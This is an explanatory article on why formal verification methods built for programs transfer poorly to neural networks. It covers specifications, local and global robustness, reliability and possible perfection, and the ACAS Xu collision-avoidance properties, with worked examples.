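# Why neural networks resist conventional program analysis: the formal verification community's reasons

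## What is being compared when programs and neural networks are verified?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement on every allowed input. It developed around programs that people write and circuits that people design, and aircraft manufacturers and chip designers now rely on it. Since about 2010, verification researchers have tried to do the same for neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numbers that a training procedure adjusts to fit examples. Their established techniques work poorly on networks. The reasons they give are that usually nobody can write down what the network should do, that the networks are very large, and that they lack the structure that program proofs rely on. They have also noticed that a network is in some respects simpler than an ordinary program. To weigh these reasons, a reader needs to know a little about what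 a verifier does, the main ways of analysing programs, and what a network looks like as program text.

### A system, an environment and a property

A verification problem consists of a system M, a model E of the environment in which the system works, and a property P that the system should have. Wing (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes "M satisfies P in E" as E, M ⊨ P. If M is a device driver, for instance, E might be a model of the operating system around it. A verifier returns either a proof that P holds or a counterexample, meaning a concrete input or run on which P fails. Engineers value the counterexample as much as the proof because it shows them where to start debugging. A proof covers every input, even when there are infinitely many, whereas testing checks one input at a time.

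A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do on every allowed input. It usually has two halves. The precondition sets out what one may assume about the input, and the postcondition sets out what must then hold of the output. For a square-root routine the precondition would be that x is not negative, and the postcondition that the result squared equals x, up to some tolerance. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the version for a network f with precondition P and postcondition Q:

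for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

A counterexample is an x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. If f is a function from a C program instead of a network, the same formula expresses the ordinary verification question about that function.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, treat soundness as a requirement on every formal method and completeness as something that tool builders can give up. Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, implies that no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct, so a tool must ask for human help, restrict itself to some programs, or accept incompleteness. An incomplete tool sometimes fails to finish or raises a false alarm, which is a warning about a correct program.

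A tool may also be sound only for an idealised program that computes with real numbers, while the actual machine rounds. Cordeiro and colleagues report the same mismatch for neural networks, where verification uses real numbers and training uses floating-point numbers.

### Turing's factorial routine

The standard model of a program proof is older than the field. In *Checking a large routine*, a talk for the inauguration of Cambridge's EDSAC computer, Turing (1949) asked how one can check that a routine is right. His text, reproduced in *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021), begins by comparing the task to checking a long addition. Because of the carries, the checker must go through the whole sum at one sitting. If the person who did the sum also wrote down the total of each column, the checker can take the columns separately.

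Turing's example computes n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) using additions only. In present-day notation, following the version that Filliâtre, in *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, wrote for the proof tool Why3, it looks like this:

```
# precondition:  n >= 0
r = 0
u = 1
while r < n:         # invariant: 0 <= r <= n  and  u = r!
    s = 1
    v = u
    while s <= r:    # invariant: 1 <= s <= r+1  and  u = s * r!
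        u = u + v
        s = s + 1
    r = r + 1
return u
# postcondition: result = n!
```

An invariant is a statement that holds every time execution reaches the top of a loop. For the inner loop, the invariant is u = s · r!. It holds on entry because s is 1 and u is r!. Each pass adds v, which is r!, to u, giving (s + 1) · r!, and then raises s by one, so the invariant holds again. The loop stops when s = r + 1, at which point u = (r + 1) · r! = (r + 1)!. The next line raises r by one, which restores u = r!, the invariant of the outer loop. When that loop stops, r = n, and so u = n!. To show that the loops do stop, Turing asked the programmer to name a quantity that keeps falling. Here that quantity is n − r for the outer loop and r − s for the inner one.

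Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes Turing's method as proving one lemma for every instruction and then combining the lemmas into a proof of the whole, and says that program proofs still follow this style. Turing actually attached his assertions to labelled points of a flow diagram rather than to each instruction, but the principle of dividing the proof into many small claims that a checker can take in any order is the same. Turing also set aside the condition that the answer must stay below 2^40, an early example of the small print just mentioned.

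The proof depends heavily on what the programmer and the mathematicians had already supplied. Factorial has a definition that the code can be proved against, and the variable u has a meaning at every stage, which is why a person could write the invariants.

### Four ways of analysing a program

Program analysis, in the strict sense, means deriving facts about all runs of a program from its text, without running it on every input. Structural test coverage doesn't do this, but it belongs in the comparison because industry relies on it. Engineers run a set of tests and record which parts of the program's text were executed. Statement coverage, the simplest measure, is the share of statements that at least one test reached. Coverage matters because a test cannot expose a fault in a line it never runs. High coverage proves nothing about untried inputs, but measuring it shows engineers which code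 the tests missed. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, note that researchers have adapted such measures to networks, treating neurons as variables and layers as statements.

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. At a line such as "if x > 0", the analysis follows both branches and records the condition for taking each one. Each path through the program therefore yields a list of conditions on the input, and a constraint solver decides whether any input meets them all and still violates the property. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) explains how a common kind of constraint solver, the SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, does this. The solver first treats each inequality as a proposition that is either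 true or false, and looks for a combination of truth values that satisfies the logic of the formula. It then checks whether any numbers satisfy all the chosen inequalities together. For example, x = 1 and y = 0 satisfy x ≥ y, y ≤ 0 and x > 0. If no numbers work, the solver adds the reason for the conflict to the formula and searches again.

Abstract interpretation, which Cousot and Cousot introduced in the late 1970s, runs the program on whole sets of values, over-approximated by simple shapes such as intervals. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1] and the program computes x − x. Plain interval arithmetic does not track that the two occurrences are the same number, so it returns [−2, 2], although the answer is always 0. The result is sound because the true value is inside the interval, but an analyser that had to prove the answer equal to 0 would raise a false alarm. In exchange for this imprecision,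 the analysis always finishes and can be fast. Urban and Miné report that Astrée, an analyser for C code in aircraft, handles programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms. It has a narrow target, run-time errors such as arithmetic overflow and invalid array accesses, and its designers chose abstractions to suit that target.

Deductive proof is Turing's method with machine support. According to Leroy, Robert Floyd rediscovered the idea in 1967, and Tony Hoare turned it into rules for program text in 1969. Hoare's rule for loops formalizes the step that the factorial proof used twice. If the loop's body preserves a statement whenever the loop condition holds, then after the loop the statement still holds and the condition does not. Each function gets a contract, made up of a precondition and a postcondition, so that a prover can check the function once and then rely on its contract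 wherever the program calls it. A tool turns the annotated program into logical formulas and passes them to a solver. In the avionics work that Urban and Miné describe, the solver proves 95% of these formulas without help, and people help with the rest. People still have to supply most of the invariants.

### A network as a few lines of code

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers through which numbers pass in one direction. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a matrix of weights A, a vector of biases b and an activation function f. The layer maps an input vector x to f(Ax + b). Ax + b is an affine map, meaning that it multiplies the inputs by constants and adds constants. The most common activation in verified networks is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Engineers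 say that a ReLU is on when it passes a number through and off when it outputs zero. Without a nonlinear function such as the ReLU between them, any number of affine layers would be equivalent to a single affine map.

The following network, called N from here on, has two inputs, one layer of two ReLUs and one output.

```
# precondition: -1 <= x1 <= 1  and  -1 <= x2 <= 1
def N(x1, x2):
    h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
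    h2 = max(0, x1 - x2)
    y  = h1 + h2
    return y
```

Its weights are 1 and −1 and its biases are zero. A trained network would have less tidy values, and could have billions of them. But training is over by the time verification starts, so the weights are constants in the program text, like the 1 in "s = s + 1". Only the inputs x1 and x2 are unknown.

One can specify and verify N by hand, for example with the postcondition y ≤ 2. If both ReLUs are on, y = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one is on, y is either x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, again at most 2, and if both are off, y is 0. So the postcondition holds. The stricter postcondition y ≤ 1 fails, because x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 give y = 2.

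Two networks in Bollig's notes, each with two inputs, three ReLUs and one output, show what training does to such a text. In one, the weights are all 0, 1 or −1, and a line of algebra shows that it computes the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. It seems to compute a rough maximum, but no one could tell that from the weights. For a network verifier (a tool that checks properties of trained networks), the two are problems of the same form and size. But a human reader can no longer say what each line of the second network is for, and deductive proof depends on a reader who can.

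### Who has drawn the comparison

Pulina and Tacchella (2010) began *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* by complaining that traditional analytical or probabilistic techniques can hardly rule out a network's misbehaviours. Leofante and colleagues count this work as the first automated verification of a network. According to the blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), the network had three hidden units and 141 training examples, and it predicted the position of the end of a robot arm from the angles of its six joints. The property to be verified was that the prediction always stays within given bounds. Pulina and Tacchella built a coarser, abstract network whose safety implied the safety of the real one, gave it to an existing solver, and refined it whenever the solver produced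 a counterexample that did not apply to the real network.

The post also raises two objections. An engineer who wants outputs in a fixed range can clamp them, and the arm's position seems to follow from its joint angles by vector addition, with no learning needed. Both objections are fair, and they suggest that the example worked because the task was close to conventional engineering, so a usable specification was available.

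Later researchers in the field emphasize different difficulties. Albarghouthi holds that networks are programs, if ugly ones, and that decades of work on program proofs can therefore carry over, although proving that a network fully does its job is unrealistic for tasks like translation. Bollig would not call a network a program in the usual sense, since a machine wrote it, but observes that it still follows a precise sequence of instructions. For Bollig, the difficulty is defining correctness. Leofante and colleagues hold that automated reasoning tools apply to networks almost unchanged, and that the difficulty is the computing effort required as networks grow. Urban and Miné take avionics practice as the standard to reach and find that established formal methods cover only software without machine learning. Bensalem and colleagues cite missing specifications, the size of networks, and the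 fact that neurons lack the clear meaning of program variables. Cordeiro and colleagues blame the specification languages used for networks, which can need a couple of thousand lines to express a property that fits on one line of mathematics.

Wing sees two key differences, the probabilistic nature of learned models and the role of data, and would add the data to the formula, giving D, M ⊨ P. The point about data is sound, because a learned model is meant to work only on the kinds of inputs that occur in the world, and someone has to specify what those are. The point about probability needs qualifying, because Wing describes the labels on a network's edges as probabilities, and in an ordinary feed-forward network they are not. The weights of N, for example, are 1 and −1, and N always returns the same output for the same input. The uncertainty lies in the inputs and the training, so verification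 of the trained network has to deal with it only if the property is stated in terms of probabilities.

Formal-methods researchers who look at whole systems, such as a car with a camera and an emergency brake, have sorted the work ahead into five challenges:

1. modelling an environment, such as street traffic, whose contents nobody can list in advance;
2. writing formal specifications for tasks such as perception;
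3. modelling the learned component, with its millions of parameters and its very large input space;
4. building reasoning engines that scale to such models;
5. designing systems that are correct by construction, so that less depends on checking them afterwards.

### Three different claims

Authors often give these reasons together. Bensalem and colleagues, for instance, say in one sentence that learned models are unlikely to reach ultra-high reliability because specifications are unavailable and the learning process is complex. It helps to separate three claims that need different evidence.

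The claim that nobody can state the property to be verified is about the task. There is no mathematical definition of a picture of a cat, so a cat recogniser that a person wrote line by line would be as hard to verify as a trained one, a tiny network would be as hard to verify as a huge one, and a faster solver would not help.

The claim that no tool can decide the property at this size assumes that someone has written the property down, which is sometimes true. Cordeiro and colleagues cite networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions, for which the engineers wrote down nine properties. One is that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. Whether a verifier can settle such a property depends on the network, the algorithm and the computer, and the limit moves as these improve. Programs have similar limits, which depend on what one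 wants to prove. Bensalem and colleagues put the limit of traditional verification at several thousand lines of code, while Urban and Miné report a few million for Astrée. The most likely explanation is that Astrée checks for the absence of run-time errors, which is a far narrower property than full correctness.

The claim that the usual techniques do not transfer is about methods, so an example of a small network with a clear specification does not refute it. N is such a network, and three cases were enough to verify it. However, it contains no loop for an invariant to describe, and h1 does not represent anything that a programmer could have written into a contract.

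## Why do most networks have no specification?

Turing could prove his factorial routine correct because mathematicians had already defined the factorial. His proof showed that the routine matches the definition on every input, a property verification researchers call functional correctness. Albarghouthi considers this an unrealistic goal for deep learning, because nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat in an image or to translate English correctly into Hindi. The lack of such definitions is also why engineers use machine learning for these tasks.

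### A specification in two lines

Sorting shows what is missing. Suppose a routine takes a list a of n numbers and returns a list b. Its full specification is:

```
for all i from 1 to n-1:  b[i] <= b[i+1]
b contains the same numbers as a, each equally often
```

Without the second line, a routine that always returned n zeros would pass. Together the two lines determine the output for every possible list without specifying how to sort, so a verifier can check any sorting algorithm against them.

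For a cat recogniser f, one can write a formula of the same shape:

for all images x: f(x) = "cat" ⇔ x shows a cat

A specification for a network that recognizes cats is hard to write because it would have to define "x shows a cat" in terms of pixel values, where x is an array of those values. The definition would have to cover cats in fog and cats half hidden behind a sofa. The designers of an automatic emergency brake face the same difficulty with "pedestrian" and "vehicle".

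Bollig remarks that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog and when it shows a cat, we probably would not need a network. The "probably" is necessary because a definition can tell us how to check an answer without telling us how to find one. For example, the postcondition of a square-root routine is only that the result squared equals x. People also train networks on tasks that are well defined. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues mention networks that learn to sort arrays or process strings, and note that the ordinary specifications for those tasks still apply. Learned programs usually lack specifications, then, only because of the tasks people choose to give to networks.

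Some newer uses of machine learning are further from a specification than cat recognition, where people at least agree on most of the answers. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, a 2025 workshop paper, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues point out that models that group data into clusters often have no ground truth. Analysts judge the clusters by their shape and spacing, or by labels from another source. For models that generate text or images, it is hard even to identify which properties to prove. One suggestion is to certify that an output is not plagiarised, but that would require a definition of plagiarism.

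### Labelled examples as the specification

Engineers have labelled examples instead of a definition. Bensalem and colleagues quote the slogan "data is the new specification", and Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, call input-output data the only specification available.

Training examples cover a tiny fraction of possible inputs. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has more than four million digits. The largest training sets that Cordeiro and colleagues mention have hundreds of millions of items, a number with nine digits. A program that stored those images and their labels in a table and answered "cat" to everything else would match the training data perfectly. Engineers would reject it because they want a network that also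 does well on new images, and the examples don't define what doing well on a new image means.

Labels can also contradict each other. If one person labels an image as a cat and another labels the same image as a fox, no function can match both labels. Bensalem and colleagues use the term Bayes error for the error rate of the best possible classifier. Training cannot reduce this error, but collecting and preparing the data more carefully can. A contradiction in a logical specification would make the specification useless, because any statement follows from a contradiction.

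One proposed remedy is specification mining, in which an algorithm infers a general rule from the examples. The rule would be a specification that covers every input, but someone would still have to judge whether it is correct, and might have only the same examples to judge it by.

Cordeiro and colleagues conclude instead that people have to write down properties for learned systems, just as they do for programs. A network cannot learn from data alone to give stable answers when its inputs change slightly, because that requirement concerns inputs outside the data set.

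### Grades instead of true and false

A specification in logic is either true or false of a program. Training works with a grade. Seshia and colleagues describe the usual objective as the average loss over m training examples, often with an added term that favours simple networks:

average loss = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₘ) / m

Each loss term ℓ measures how far the network's output on one example is from the label. A lower average is better, but no particular value means "correct". One counterexample disproves a statement about all inputs, but one bad answer among a million barely changes the average loss. Engineers also weigh several measures against each other, such as accuracy and stability under small changes to the input. Logical properties are easier to combine, because proving A and B separately proves that a program has both, and either proof can serve as a premise in a larger one.

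Researchers have proposed logics that return a degree of satisfaction, and rulebooks that rank requirements by importance. A simpler way out is a threshold, since "the error rate is at most 1%" is either true or false. Bensalem and colleagues find such a requirement relatively straightforward for object detection. Their definition of the error rate, in slightly different notation, is

error rate = Σₓ [f(x) ≠ t(x)] · p(x)

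where f is the network, t(x) is the true answer for input x, and p(x) is the probability that x occurs in use. The bracket counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Safety engineers call the same quantity the probability of failure on demand, a demand being an occasion on which the system has to act.

The formula is precise, but nobody can write down two of its functions, t and p. The first, t, is the same missing definition of a cat. Engineers can estimate the error rate by collecting inputs and asking people to label them, but a verifier cannot prove anything about t without its definition. The second, p, causes difficulties even for properties that do not mention the true answer.

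### Inputs and surroundings that nobody has described

The precondition of a sorting routine is easy to state, because the input only has to be a list of numbers. An image classifier will receive only a tiny fraction of the possible input arrays, since nearly all of them look like static. Cordeiro and colleagues call the inputs that a network will encounter the data manifold. A specification should apply only on this manifold, because there is no reason to require any particular behaviour elsewhere. In most cases, however, nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the manifold.

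Whether network N from the previous section satisfies the postcondition y ≤ 1 depends on the precondition. The postcondition fails for some inputs between −1 and 1, but it holds whenever both inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5. An engineer who knew that only the smaller inputs occur would have a proof, while one who didn't would have a counterexample and no way to tell whether it matters.

According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the usual workaround is to treat small regions around every training input, taken together, as the manifold. This is a rough substitute, because a photograph of a cat that resembles no training image lies outside every region, and the proof does not cover it. Newer specification languages can refer to a data set stored in a file, so engineers don't have to write millions of regions by hand, but they still have to decide whether the data set represents the inputs the network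 will receive. Seshia and colleagues would rather describe the inputs with a probabilistic program, which generates scenes at random with stated probabilities, though someone would have to justify those probabilities too.

If the network is part of a machine, the verifier also needs a model of the machine's surroundings. A device driver interacts with the operating system only through a well-defined interface, so an engineer can list everything that might happen to it. The designers of a self-driving car cannot make such a list, because they do not know how many people and vehicles will be around it. They also have not thought of some of the variables that matter, let alone given the car sensors to measure them.

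The traditional way to handle an unknown environment is to let it do anything within certain limits and prove that the system remains safe. In traffic, if other drivers may do anything, some behaviour will always cause a crash, so the verifier would report mostly accidents that no design could prevent. Probabilities would rule out the far-fetched cases, but someone has to estimate them, often for human behaviour. Another approach is to compute the weakest assumptions under which the system is safe and check that they hold while it runs. Researchers have so far shown this to be feasible in simple cases. These difficulties arise however the controller is built, although engineers often use learning because the environment is this complicated.

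### Possible perfection

Bensalem and colleagues also draw on reliability engineering, where engineers apply the notion of "possible perfection" to safety-critical software. They argue that failures in machine-learning models are too easy to find, and that a perfect or even possibly perfect model for a real-world application seems unlikely.

*Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) cites the rule that a catastrophic failure should not be expected in the entire operational life of an aircraft type. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If there are a hundred potential catastrophic failures, each may have a probability of only about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Random testing can establish failure rates down to about 10⁻⁴, but a test campaign for 10⁻⁹ could take 114,000 years.

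Aviation guidelines therefore concentrate on evidence that the software correctly implements its requirements, and ask for more of it where a failure would be worse. But it was unclear why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate. Bev Littlewood, a reliability researcher, suggested attaching a probability to the claim that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it is in use. Perfection differs from correctness, which is relative to the written requirements. Software that correctly implements the wrong requirements is correct but not perfect. As perfect software never fails,

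P(failure on a demand) = P(failure on a demand, if imperfect) × P(imperfect)

and so the probability of failure cannot exceed the probability of imperfection. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, extend the calculation to n independent demands:

P(no failure in n demands) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

Here p is the probability that the software has no faults, and q is the probability that it fails on a given demand if it does have faults. Suppose q is one in a million. If p is 0.99, the chance of getting through 100 million demands without a failure is 99%, and it never drops below that however many demands follow. If p is 0, the chance is 37% after one million demands and practically nil after 100 million. Once engineers have found a failure that can occur in use, p is 0 for that version of the system. A network whose failures are easy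 to find therefore has no such minimum chance of avoiding failure, and a low error rate does not make up for this over a long enough life.

On this account, a proof of correctness is evidence that raises p, but never to 1. The requirements may be wrong, which Rushby thinks is the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems, or someone may have mistranslated them into logic. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) lists, among the evidence that could support a claim of perfection, a formal specification that people trust to capture the critical properties, a proof that the software meets it, and tests without failures. Of these, only the tests are available for a network without a specification.

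However, the contrast between software and networks is weaker than Bensalem and colleagues suggest, because reliability researchers never meant perfection to apply to software in general. Littlewood and Rushby developed the idea for systems with two channels, and claim possible perfection only for an extremely simple one. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim it was absolutely correct. It was required to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than 10⁻³. The backup is hard-wired and far simpler, so a claim of perfection might have been possible there. Littlewood and Rushby show that if the main system's probability of failure on demand and the backup's probability of imperfection are both known, the probability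 that both systems fail on a demand is no greater than their product. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, likewise restrict this result to special cases in which one channel is simple enough.

So a large network is in much the same position as Sizewell's main system, except that its failures are known rather than presumed. Bensalem and colleagues propose a similar remedy, a monitor that runs beside the network and warns of inputs the network may get wrong. They admit that a monitor that rejected every input would make any network safe but useless.

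It also matters which failures count. Bensalem and colleagues point to adversarial attacks, which slightly alter an input to make the network err. Perfection concerns failures in operation, so an altered image counts against perfection only if the image could reach the network in use. This is likely for a malware detector but less likely for a camera inside a sealed machine. Image classifiers also misclassify ordinary photographs, however, and those errors count wherever the classifiers are used. The argument fails for tiny networks with a definite task. One of Bollig's networks computes the larger of two numbers exactly, so it is as perfect as any program.

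### Probabilities instead of proofs

If networks cannot be made perfect, a specification could require less than perfection. Mangal and colleagues hypothesize that correctness properties of networks need to be probabilistic. A network that misbehaves only on very unlikely inputs might reasonably count as correct. A verifier would then not need to prove a property for all inputs, and a single counterexample would not be enough to show that the network is incorrect. For N, if all inputs between −1 and 1 are equally likely, the postcondition y ≤ 1 holds with probability 11/16. If the inputs always lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the probability is 1. The result therefore depends on the distribution of inputs, which Mangal and colleagues would approximate from the available data.

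They also argue that training is random, so a trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly on all inputs. This is a weaker reason, because a trained network is as fixed as any other program, and programmers make mistakes unpredictably too. Rushby interprets the probability of perfection by imagining all the programs that comparable teams might have written for the same job. Nobody concludes from this that a sorting routine needs a probabilistic specification.

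Sampling is the simplest way to check a probabilistic property. If 3,000 inputs drawn independently from the real distribution produce no failure, the failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, because a network with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing. Bensalem and colleagues want guarantees of this form for networks, with an error of at most ε and confidence above 1 − δ. They accept that this is weaker than a proof, which they consider infeasible because the environment is so uncertain. Showing by sampling that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹, at the same 95% confidence, requires about three billion inputs. Mangal and colleagues hope that symbolic methods, such as abstract interpretation, can reduce the number.

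A probabilistic specification allows a property to fail on some inputs, but the property still has to be defined. To estimate how often a cat recogniser is right, someone has to label each sample with the right answer. People can do this one image at a time, so accuracy can be measured even though nobody can write a definition of a cat that covers every image.

Conventional systems can have probabilistic requirements too. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey of methods for verifying systems with random behaviour, describes safety integrity levels, which set acceptable probabilities or rates of failure and underlie many technical standards. Engineers have used such verification methods to calculate how likely a pacemaker design is to work correctly. In conventional practice, though, the probabilistic requirement usually applies to the whole system, and the software inside it has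 to be correct. Mangal and colleagues would apply a probabilistic requirement to the software component itself.

### Is the gap in the network or in the task?

Seshia and colleagues locate the difficulty in the task, because if a network imitates human perception, a formal specification of that task is very hard or impossible to write. A hand-written pedestrian detector would therefore have no specification either, and a network trained to sort has the same two-line specification as any other sorting routine. Bensalem and colleagues contrast software, which has specifications, with machine-learning models, which lack them, but they are comparing programs that do different jobs.

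A programmer who writes a pedestrian detector by hand has to choose explicit criteria, such as a range of heights or a pattern of movement, and colleagues can read them and object. Training a network on examples produces no such list. Even the handwritten criteria are less formal than a specification, because they describe how the detector works, and nobody could prove from them that it finds pedestrians.

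Most ordinary software probably has no full specification either. The textbook chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* says that what software is intended to do is an informal matter and must partly remain so, though engineers capture as much of it as they can in their requirements. The chapter concerns software developed under IEC 61508, an international safety standard, where one would expect more care than usual. In *Miscomputation in software* (2017), written partly as a dialogue, one speaker insists that software is either correct or not. Another replies that this may be nice theory, but imperfect software can still be acceptable in practice.

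Program analysis succeeds without a full specification because it can check generic properties. A program should not divide by zero or read beyond the end of an array, and concurrent processes should not deadlock (wait for each other forever). These requirements come from the programming language and the machine, so they are the same for a payroll system and a flight controller. Astrée can therefore check avionics code without anyone defining what it means to fly an aircraft correctly.

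Proving most of these properties is of little use for a network. N has no loop that could run forever, no array index that could go out of range and no second process to wait for. Numerical overflow is possible in principle, but a network without it can still misclassify a pedestrian as a shadow. In a program, logic errors often cause crashes, so a proof that there are no crashes also rules out many other mistakes. A network runs normally even when its answer is wrong, so the same proof does not show that its answers are right.

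Network verifiers therefore need a property that applies to many networks and is worth proving. Local robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input should not materially change the output, comes closest. Albarghouthi says researchers study it more than any other property of networks partly because it is generic, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still describes robustness against adversarial changes as the most studied property.

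## What do verifiers prove instead, and what does that leave open?

Cordeiro and colleagues sort the properties that network verifiers check into three families. Geometric properties, such as local robustness, describe how the output behaves near particular data points. Hyperproperties must hold for every input, whether or not it resembles the data. Domain-specific properties depend on what the inputs and outputs mean, for example a distance in feet or an instruction to turn left. People can write these properties down because none of them has to define the whole task.

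### Local robustness

Interest in robustness grew out of a discovery about image classifiers. About 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes to pixels too small to see could make even very accurate networks give a different answer. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. Local robustness requires that there be none close to a given data point. In the version that Cordeiro and colleagues give, a network f is robust around the point x̂ if

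for all x: ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ

The double bars measure distance, ε limits how far the input may move, and δ limits how far the output may move in response. Verifiers often measure the distance between two images as the largest change in any single pixel. The inputs within ε of x̂ then form a box, though researchers still call it a ball. For a classifier, a requirement that the label stay the same usually replaces the right-hand side.

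At the point x̂ = (0.5, 0), network N outputs 1. Within the ball of radius ε = 0.1 around x̂, x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1, so both ReLUs stay active and y = 2·x1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2. N is therefore robust around x̂ for δ = 0.2 but not for δ = 0.1.

The formula is an ordinary precondition and postcondition, because x̂ is fixed and anyone can compute f(x̂) before the verifier starts. Nobody has to define a cat, because the network's own answer at x̂ is the standard for nearby images. But a network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust by this standard. If a network mistakes a photograph of a fox for a cat, proving it robust around that photograph means proving that it makes the same mistake on every nearby image. Using a person's label for x̂ instead of the network's answer solves this, but only for images that somebody has labelled.

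The difference between two pictures' pixel values is also a poor measure of how different they look to people. Moving a picture one pixel to the left can turn the pixels along an outline from black to white, the largest change a pixel can undergo, yet hardly anyone would notice. The shifted picture lies outside the ball unless ε is so large that the ball also contains pictures of other things.

The most serious limit is that a proof covers one ball around one data point. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) describe what this meant for a small robot car. They took 385 photographs of a LEGO road from the car and trained a network with about 234,000 parameters to find the centre of the track. They reduced the images to 112 by 112 grey pixels to make verification easier, then tried to prove local robustness.

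None of the tools proved it. One leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, would have needed modification, because it expects a classifier and this network outputs coordinates. Two others did not support some of the network's operations, one stopped with an error, and one reached no verdict. The last tool, NNV, computed bounds on the output. When each pixel of the normalised image could change by 0.001, the bounds placed the centre of the track between 9 and 107 on a horizontal scale of 112. With changes of 0.01, they covered the whole image. If the normalised pixels run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level.

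Bukhari and colleagues read the wide bounds as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes. But the bounds might equally be wide because NNV over-approximates, just as interval arithmetic gives a range of values for x − x, which is always 0. A second network, trained with the robustness requirement added to its loss, met the requirement far more often in tests, but NNV's bounds for it were no tighter.

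Bukhari and colleagues concluded that verification in practice gives no real guarantee for data the network has not seen. Nobody can specify the set of road pictures, so people verify local properties at points in the data they already have. Better tools might have produced the proofs, but they would not have changed this conclusion.

### Properties of every input

Hyperproperties do not depend on a data set. Global robustness, for instance, requires that any two input points within ε of each other have outputs within δ of each other. N has this property for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, since changing each of its two inputs by at most 0.1 changes y by at most 0.2 from any starting point.

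A hyperproperty is a property that compares several runs of a program. Global robustness is a hyperproperty because it compares two runs, with neither input fixed in advance. The verifier in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checks it by placing two copies of the network side by side. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and the inputs are no longer confined to a small ball. The method succeeded only on small networks.

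No useful classifier can keep the same label under every small change to every input. A classifier that uses at least two labels has a boundary between them, and two almost identical inputs on either side of it get different labels. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a weaker requirement, confidence-based robustness, which allows the label to change only near such a boundary. They also list global equivalence, the property that two networks give similar outputs on every input. An engineer might want this after replacing a large network with a smaller one.

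Global robustness covers every input, including arrays that look like static, and a classifier can fail the property on those alone. A network that always answers "cat" satisfies both global and local robustness, so covering every input still does not show that the network recognizes cats correctly.

### ACAS Xu

Domain-specific properties can come closer to what users want. The best-known examples concern ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises only on horizontal manoeuvres. It is a variant of ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, which regulators required on large commercial aircraft after mid-air collisions. ACAS X relies on advice computed in advance by solving a decision problem under uncertainty.

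Katz and colleagues report that the developers of ACAS Xu first stored the advice in a lookup table. The table took more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about fitting it on certified avionics hardware. The developers therefore explored neural networks that approximate the table, and ended with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

Seven quantities describe an encounter. Two of them are the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which the developers restricted to nine values. The developers trained one network for each of the 45 combinations of these two values. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. It returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left and weak right (turns of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and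 strong right (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a bad advisory somewhere between the tested points. Katz and colleagues therefore formalised ten properties, one more than Cordeiro and colleagues count. Property 3 is the one about an intruder directly ahead and closing, for which the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Its precondition consists of five intervals:

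| Input | Unit | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | feet | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| Angle to the intruder, relative to own heading | radians | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Intruder's heading, relative to own heading | radians | 3.10 or more |
| Own speed | feet per second | 980 or more |
| Intruder's speed | feet per second | 960 or more |

The postcondition is that at least one of the other four advisories has a lower score than "clear of conflict".

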